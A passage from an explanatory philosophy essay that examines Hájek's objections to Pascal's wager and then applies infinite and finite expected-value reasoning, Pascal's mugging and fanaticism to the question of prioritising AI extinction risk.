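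The two positions are compatible. The 2024 point about arithmetic explains why the third premise alone can't justify wagering for God over deliberating. A new decision rule would be a further premise about what to choose when the arithmetic doesn't settle the choice. Pascal states no such premise, so his own argument is still invalid.

The values are also undefined for different reasons. In the coin toss, you know every probability and payoff, but their weighted sum is undefined. You can still see that wagering outright gives you twice the chance of heaven and no chance of hell. In the deliberation case, a probability is missing, so you can't set up the sum.

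One could try every possible value for the missing number, the chance that deliberating ends in belief. In Pascal's original table this doesn't help him, since any positive chance brings back the tie. If hell is infinitely bad, any chance strictly between 0 and 1 makes deliberating worth ∞ − ∞, as with the coin toss. A rule that settles the coin toss would then settle this case too, whatever that chance is. So the difference between the two kinds of undefined value may matter less here.

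### Finite heaven and infinite hell

The other version needs no new rule to recommend belief. Let h be the value of salvation, now finite:

| | If God exists | If there is no God |
|---|---|---|
| Wagering for God | h | a |
| Wagering against God | −∞ | c |

- Wagering for God is worth hp + a(1 − p), which is finite.
- Wagering against God is worth −∞ × p + c(1 − p), which is −∞.
- Tossing a fair coin is worth half of something finite plus half of −∞, which is −∞.

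Any mixed strategy has an expected utility of −∞, even one where you wager for God unless a single ticket in a million is drawn. Wagering for God outright is the only option with a finite expected utility, so it has the highest, and the third premise requires it.

In the original version, any chance of an infinite heaven, however small, made a strategy as good as belief, which ruined the argument. In this table the same arithmetic supports the argument, because any chance of an infinite hell makes a strategy as bad as unbelief. But the argument now rests on fear of hell, not on Pascal's "infinity of an infinitely happy life to gain". The calculation doesn't depend on the size of h, so wagering for God would still win if salvation were no better than an ordinary life on earth.

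### Believers who lapse

Both versions assume that someone who wagers for God is certain to avoid hell if God exists. Two remarks in Hájek's 2003 paper suggest an objection to that assumption, although he does not make the objection there. He argued that whatever you do, you should give some positive probability to ending up wagering for God. He also noted that a believer might permanently lose that belief, in which case Pascal's table is too simple.

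Put these together. Suppose that God's existence has a probability of one in ten, that a person who sincerely sets out to believe has a 90% chance of dying a believer, and that a person who sets out to live without God has a 5% chance. Both versions of the wager then give every option the same value:

| What you do now | Chance of heaven | Chance of hell | Value if heaven is infinite | Value if heaven is finite |
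|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set out to believe | 9% | 1% | Undefined | −∞ |
| Toss a fair coin | 4.75% | 5.25% | Undefined | −∞ |
| Set out not to believe | 0.5% | 9.5% | Undefined | −∞ |

The exact numbers don't matter, as long as each option leaves some chance of heaven and some chance of hell. If heaven is infinitely good, no act has an expected utility of ∞ any more, so a rule that prefers ∞ to an undefined value doesn't help us choose. If heaven is only finitely good, every act has an expected utility of −∞.

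A defender could insist that wagering for God means keeping the belief until death, so that a person who lapses never wagered for God at all. But then nobody can simply choose to wager for God today, because you can only choose to begin, and you might lapse later. A better, theological reply is that only the chance of lapsing if God exists matters, and perhaps God would never let a sincere believer fall away. But you must be certain of this, because the problem returns if you give even one chance in a billion to a God who lets believers lapse and then damns them.

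Setting out to believe is still clearly the best option in the table, because it gives the highest chance of heaven and the lowest chance of hell. One could therefore add a rule of preferring any option that is better in both respects, which would make setting out to believe the right choice. But this is close to Schlesinger's rule of choosing the best chance of salvation, and with that rule Pascal would not need an infinite hell.

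### Justice and mercy

Hájek objects that Pascal would not have accepted either version. In the *Pensées*, Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast "is less vast" than mercy towards the elect. If mercy gives the elect ∞ and justice gives the outcast −∞, the two are equally vast. The version with a finite heaven is further from Pascal, since its infinite damnation makes justice vaster than mercy.

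One could try to preserve the comparison by using surreal numbers, with salvation set at ω and damnation at −√ω. Hell would then be infinitely bad, heaven would be infinitely better than hell is bad, and wagering outright would beat every mixed strategy. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, so salvation would no longer be unsurpassable, and Hájek's dilemma would return.

Some readers, including Michael Martin, think Pascal himself meant that damnation is infinitely bad. *A Thoroughly Modern Wager* goes further and argues that consistency requires it, because any reason to give eternal salvation infinite positive utility is also a reason to give eternal damnation infinite negative utility. A believer who already thinks of hell as endless torment will not object to the second line of the table. But the wager then has a premise that Pascal's does not, and a doubter has to find that premise credible.

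### Ratios instead of quantities

Bartha's relative utilities are a more direct answer to the dilemma. His ratio compares two outcomes, A and B, from a base point Z:

U(A, B; Z) = (U(A) − U(Z)) / (U(B) − U(Z))

If Z is worth 0, A is worth 50 and B is worth 100, the ratio is one half. You would also consider A exactly as good as a one-half chance of B with Z as the alternative. If the ratio is understood as that chance, it makes sense even when B's value isn't finite. Suppose B is salvation and Z is an ordinary life. An even chance of salvation then has a ratio of ½ to salvation, and a one-in-a-million chance has a ratio of one millionth. If a dollar adds nothing to salvation, salvation with an extra dollar has a ratio of exactly 1.

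With these ratios, no finite addition improves salvation, and a smaller chance of salvation is worth less. To Hájek, it had seemed impossible to combine these two properties. Bartha concludes that Hájek's philosophical worries disappear, and he seems right about the formal problem. But the ratios depend on your already preferring a larger chance of salvation to a smaller one. That preference is very reasonable, but Pascal's own calculation failed to support it. Hájek and Jackson therefore describe the result as a rescue of the wager with a changed third premise.

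Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proved a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem using hyperreal numbers, another system with infinite and infinitesimal members. The theorem derives the rule of maximising expected utility from conditions on a person's preferences. Herzberg's version answers the complaint that infinite values have no place in decision theory, but not the complaint that Pascal's infinity can't grow.

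Of the twelve reformulations Hájek reviewed in 2018, some change the table and others change the decision rule. Rota's approach drops the numbers. It assumes only that a believer does much better than an unbeliever if God exists, and at most slightly worse if not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes describe this approach as apparently faithful to Pascal's theology. But Rota addresses it to people who think God's existence is at least as likely as not, whereas Pascal had promised an argument for anyone who gave it any chance at all.

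## What the argument implies for putting AI risk first

Pascal's argument is meant to work however unlikely God's existence is, and Hájek and Jackson list several writers who sought the same advantage on other subjects. Anthony Kenny argued in 1985 that a worldwide nuclear war would have negative infinite utility. Others wanted to ban DNA research because it might produce bacteria that could wipe out humanity. On artificial intelligence, Hájek and Jackson cite a magazine article by the philosopher Derek Leben, *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020). By their account, Leben holds that a chance of infinite loss makes the risks of pursuing AI outweigh the benefits.

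That is only the first half of what Leben argues. He gives the case against AI three premises:

1. If something has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, that risk outweighs any finite expected benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

The word "plausible" is meant to exclude fears like the one behind a 2008 lawsuit, that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Leben finds all three premises extremely credible, but he adds a second catastrophe. Humanity might never build AI and then go extinct from a threat that only a superintelligent system could have protected it from. He argues that when both catastrophes are plausible, the infinite losses cancel out and only finite considerations remain, which favor creating AI because it might end poverty and disease.

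The cancellation doesn't work. Building AI is worth −∞ plus some finite benefits, which is still −∞, and not building it is also worth −∞, so the benefits can't break the tie. A new rule that set infinite losses aside whenever both options carry them would favor building AI even if building it brought a 90% chance of extinction and not building it brought a 1% chance.

### When every policy leaves some risk

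Suppose that extinction is worth −∞ and that some policy would make it impossible. That policy would have a finite expected utility and every other policy would be worth −∞, so you should adopt it. The argument would be valid for the same reason as the wager with a finite heaven and an infinite hell.

No real policy offers such a guarantee. Someone might break a ban on advanced AI, and a safety technique might fail. Let B be the finite value of a future in which humanity survives.

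- With a 10% risk of extinction, the future is worth 0.1 × (−∞) + 0.9B, which is −∞.
- With a 5% risk, it is worth 0.05 × (−∞) + 0.95B, which is also −∞.

Treating extinction as infinitely bad in order to put AI risk first removes the reason to reduce that risk, because any act that leaves some chance of extinction then has an expected value of negative infinity. Halving the risk or letting it rise to 90% would leave that value unchanged. Hájek found the same tie among all acts in Pascal's wager, where the infinite value is positive.

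Leben's threshold does not solve the problem. If a policy brought the risk below the threshold, you could ignore the remaining risk and give the policy a finite value, but then only crossing the threshold would matter. With a threshold of one in a million, cutting the risk from 50% to two in a million would be worthless, while cutting it from two in a million to one in two million would be infinitely valuable.

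Applying Hájek's objection to AI in this way is a reconstruction. In a long 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, he did not discuss AI risk but did discuss the obvious repair. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested a version of Schlesinger's rule, which is to choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward. Hájek found this plausible but wanted to know what general rule lay behind it, since you would need the tie-breaker all the time.

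For AI, the matching rule is to choose the policy with the lowest chance of extinction. It correctly ranks a policy with a 5% risk above one with a 10% risk. But ordinary goods matter only when two policies carry exactly the same risk, which almost never happens. If a cure for every known disease raised the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion, the rule would forbid it.

### Counting lives instead

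Hájek's argument about infinite rewards does not affect arguments with finite stakes. Suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and that a safety programme would lower its probability from 10% to 9%. The programme would save an expected 80 million lives, which is 1% of 8 billion.

| What you do | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Run the programme | 80 million |
| Toss a fair coin to decide whether to run it | 40 million |
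| Run it only if one ticket in a million wins | 80 |
| Do nothing | 0 |

With a finite expected value, running the programme is better than tossing a coin to decide whether to run it, and a larger reduction in risk is better than a smaller one. Hájek's objection depended on half of infinity still being infinity, but here the coin toss would cut the expected value from 80 million to 40 million.

But AI risk no longer comes first automatically. If the same money and effort could save 100 million people from disease, disease should come first. A programme that lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation, and more alternatives could outrank it. So the finite argument is valid, but whether AI risk should come first depends on estimates that the infinite version was supposed to make unnecessary.

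Longtermists, who hold that our effects on the far future matter greatly, can raise the stakes by counting people not yet born. Hájek raised a doubt about such reasoning in the 80,000 Hours interview. If you help someone across the road instead of going to the pub, you slightly change other people's timing, and eventually which children are born. He doubts there is any fact about how the rest of history would have gone if you had chosen the pub. He prefers to judge acts by their expected consequences, using reasonable subjective probabilities. The table above does this, so his doubt does not refute it, but the case for reducing AI risk is then subject to any problems with expected value itself.

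### A mugger with a finite offer

The best-known of these problems is Pascal's mugging, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described in 2007 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned into a dialogue in 2009. A mugger with no weapon offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal values the money in the wallet at one happy day and thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver. The offer is therefore worth 1,000 quadrillion divided by 10 quadrillion, or 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

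Hájek's objection doesn't help here either. Tossing a coin to decide whether to pay the mugger would be worth half as much as paying, so paying is the single best option. The calculation has no infinities or ties, yet its conclusion still looks absurd. Hájek and Jackson extend the case to one without a mugger. There is a tiny chance that any stranger in a stadium would give you a vast reward in return for your wallet, so by the same reasoning you should keep giving your wallet away.

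Some arguments for work on AI risk come close to this. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction then saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and seems better than an action certain to save 1,000. Someone who accepts such comparisons without limit accepts fanaticism, the view that for any sure finite good and any positive probability, there is a finite good so large that getting it with that probability is better than getting the sure good.

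One way to avoid fanaticism is to put a ceiling on how valuable anything can be. Hájek argued against this in the same interview because he thinks each additional person should count equally. Wiblin added that with a ceiling, the value of creating one more person on Earth might depend on how many aliens there are. These objections make a ceiling awkward for someone whose concern is saving lives.

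### Ignoring very small probabilities

You could instead treat small enough probabilities as zero. The philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith holds that a rational person may do this in any decision. Hájek told 80,000 Hours that for practical purposes you have to be dogmatic about the strangest possibilities, and may not even include them in your picture of the world. But he thinks this is hard to justify in theory, because your evidence rarely rules these possibilities out completely.

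The rule also needs a threshold, and small probabilities add up. In *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, Gregory Lewis puts the chance that engine failure causes a fatal crash at no more than one in a million per flight. If a pilot skips a briefing, probably nothing will go wrong. Yet we admire pilots who train for emergencies they will probably never see, and we don't think of them as victims of Pascal's mugging. With millions of flights a year, an airline industry that ignored one-in-a-million risks on each flight would soon have crashes.

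Hájek and Jackson report other difficulties. Petra Kosonen argues that people who discount small probabilities will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be implausibly averse to risk or have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Jeffrey Russell finds plausible principles on both sides.

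This dispute matters most to someone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance of saving trillions. A government deciding whether to lower the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point can reject fanaticism and still go ahead. Few people would ignore probabilities as high as 1%, since they would then also have to ignore the risk of fire in most homes.

### Catastrophes on the other side

Even if you take tiny probabilities seriously, they may not all favor the same action. This is the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. In a common form of it, described in the blog post *Where Does Pascal's Wager Fail?*, one god might punish you for not being a Christian and another might punish you for being one, and the two possibilities are supposed to cancel out. Hájek and Jackson report that Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan make a similar reply to the mugger. For every mugger who promises a reward if you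 pay, there could be another who would give you a similar reward for refusing.

With finite values, the two possibilities cancel only if their expected values are exactly equal, and even weak evidence for one of them could upset the balance. A better form of the objection is that when probabilities are this small, nobody can tell which possibility has the greater expected value. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan argues that if you act on a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the future, you should also consider the chance that you will make a stranger late home, so that he conceives a different child who turns out to be the wisest person in history. People are very bad at estimating such probabilities, and there are countless similar possibilities.

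Leben's second catastrophe is the most serious rival in the case of AI. His infinite losses do not cancel, but you can subtract one finite loss from another. Suppose that delaying advanced AI would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, but raise the risk of extinction from other causes, such as a pandemic that AI could have stopped, by 0.3 points. The delay would then save 56 million expected lives instead of 80 million. If the other risks rose by more than one point, the delay would do more harm than good.

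The many-gods objection is weaker against putting AI risk first than against Pascal, because we can study how dangerous pandemics are and whether AI would help to stop them, whereas a god who punishes Christians is as easy to invent as one who punishes atheists. The objection also depends on the policy. Delaying AI could raise the other risks, but a safety technique that works without causing delay would not.

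### Is the probability tiny?

Some critics consider worry about AI catastrophe Pascalian because they think such a catastrophe is very unlikely. The blog post *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) calls the evidence for existential risk from AI negligible and compares extinction by AI to death at the hands of superintelligent aliens. It argues that belief in this risk and Pascal's wager both give too little weight to the probability of an outcome. In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), Cory Doctorow denies that AI is intelligent or that current techniques will make it so. He regards worry about intelligent AI as a distraction at best and a cynical marketing ploy at worst.

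The standard reply comes from Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*. He argues that Pascal's wager failed because the Christian God had a tiny probability and equally unlikely possibilities had opposite payoffs for the same act, not because the prize was so large. People who hear of a large payoff and think of Pascal then assume, without checking, that the probability must be tiny. Yudkowsky's examples were unlimited computation and freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, not AI. But he has also rejected any case for work on existential risk that multiplies a tiny probability by a huge impact. If your project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, he argues, there should be another with a better chance.

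A critic in the online discussion *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs* answers that a finite version of the wager works only if the probability is high enough, so its advocates are likely to overestimate that probability. The warning is fair, since someone who already wants to work on a problem has a motive to find it probable. But it is a reason to examine the estimates, which can't be done by pointing out that the stakes are high.

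Published estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Even 5% is 500 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

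These numbers are rough, because nobody has a record of correctly forecasting human extinction and the answer doubled depending on how the question was worded. The question also covered futures in which people survive but lose control, so multiplying 5% by 8 billion deaths would overstate the expected loss of life. But even if the true probability were a hundred times lower than the researchers thought, it would still be one in 2,000, which is far too high to dismiss like a mugger's promise.

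Some writers put the probability much higher. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines two publications from that year, the scenario "AI 2027" and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. El Louadi reads both as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. That is too strong for "AI 2027", which has an alternative ending in which people keep control, and the book's title is conditional on somebody building such a system. But he is right that neither work rests on a remote possibility. He disputes the steps from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence and then to lethal misalignment, meaning that the system's goals conflict with human survival. If his criticisms are right, the authors have misjudged the evidence. They would be reasoning like Pascal only if they accepted that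 the probability was minute and told us to act anyway.

### The probability that you make a difference

A high risk of catastrophe does not show that any particular effort is worthwhile. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, illustrates this with a coin that God will toss at the end of time. Everyone goes to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet, and you don't believe him. It wouldn't help him to reply that the chance of hell is 50%, because your decision should depend on the chance that paying him will change the result.

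For a government, the two probabilities may be closely connected. A commenter on Thornley's post argues that when people call AI safety a mugging, they often mean that society should not act on such an unlikely danger. Pointing out that the risk is high is then a good answer, provided that society could do something about it. Thornley accepts this, but he had in mind individuals deciding whether to work on AI safety, for whom the missing premise is much more doubtful.

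Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives the usual defence, that the chance of successfully reducing the risk is more like 1% than astronomically small, and that ordinary expected value works well for chances of 1%. A large research programme might have a 1% chance of preventing the end of humanity, but one donor or researcher rarely will. Thornley thinks that your chance is still high enough, because the situation is unsettled and you are at most about four personal connections from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This is weak evidence, because almost everyone else is about as close to those people, including those who want the opposite policy, and most of us have never influenced a president.

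Another commenter on Thornley's post offers a better argument, that many actions with tiny effects can together make a large difference. Suppose 100,000 people working on AI safety would together lower the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. That is an average of one in 5 million each, which, with 8 billion lives at stake, amounts to 1,600 expected lives saved per person. If they all ignored chances that small, nobody would do the work, and the risk would not fall by those two points.

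The same is true of airline safety and voting, but there we have much better evidence about what the combined effort achieves, because crashes and votes can be counted. A commenter in the discussion *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?* argues that it is harder to make a difference in AI safety, and to know whether you have made one, than in cancer research, where scientists make useful breakthroughs every year. The two percentage points in the example are an assumption, so the estimate of 1,600 lives is only as credible as that assumption.

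An individual's effort might also backfire, for example if a safety technique makes it easier to build more dangerous systems. If your work has a one-in-5-million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a one-in-6-million chance of causing it, its net value falls from 1,600 expected lives to about 270. A modest error in either estimate could make the net value negative.
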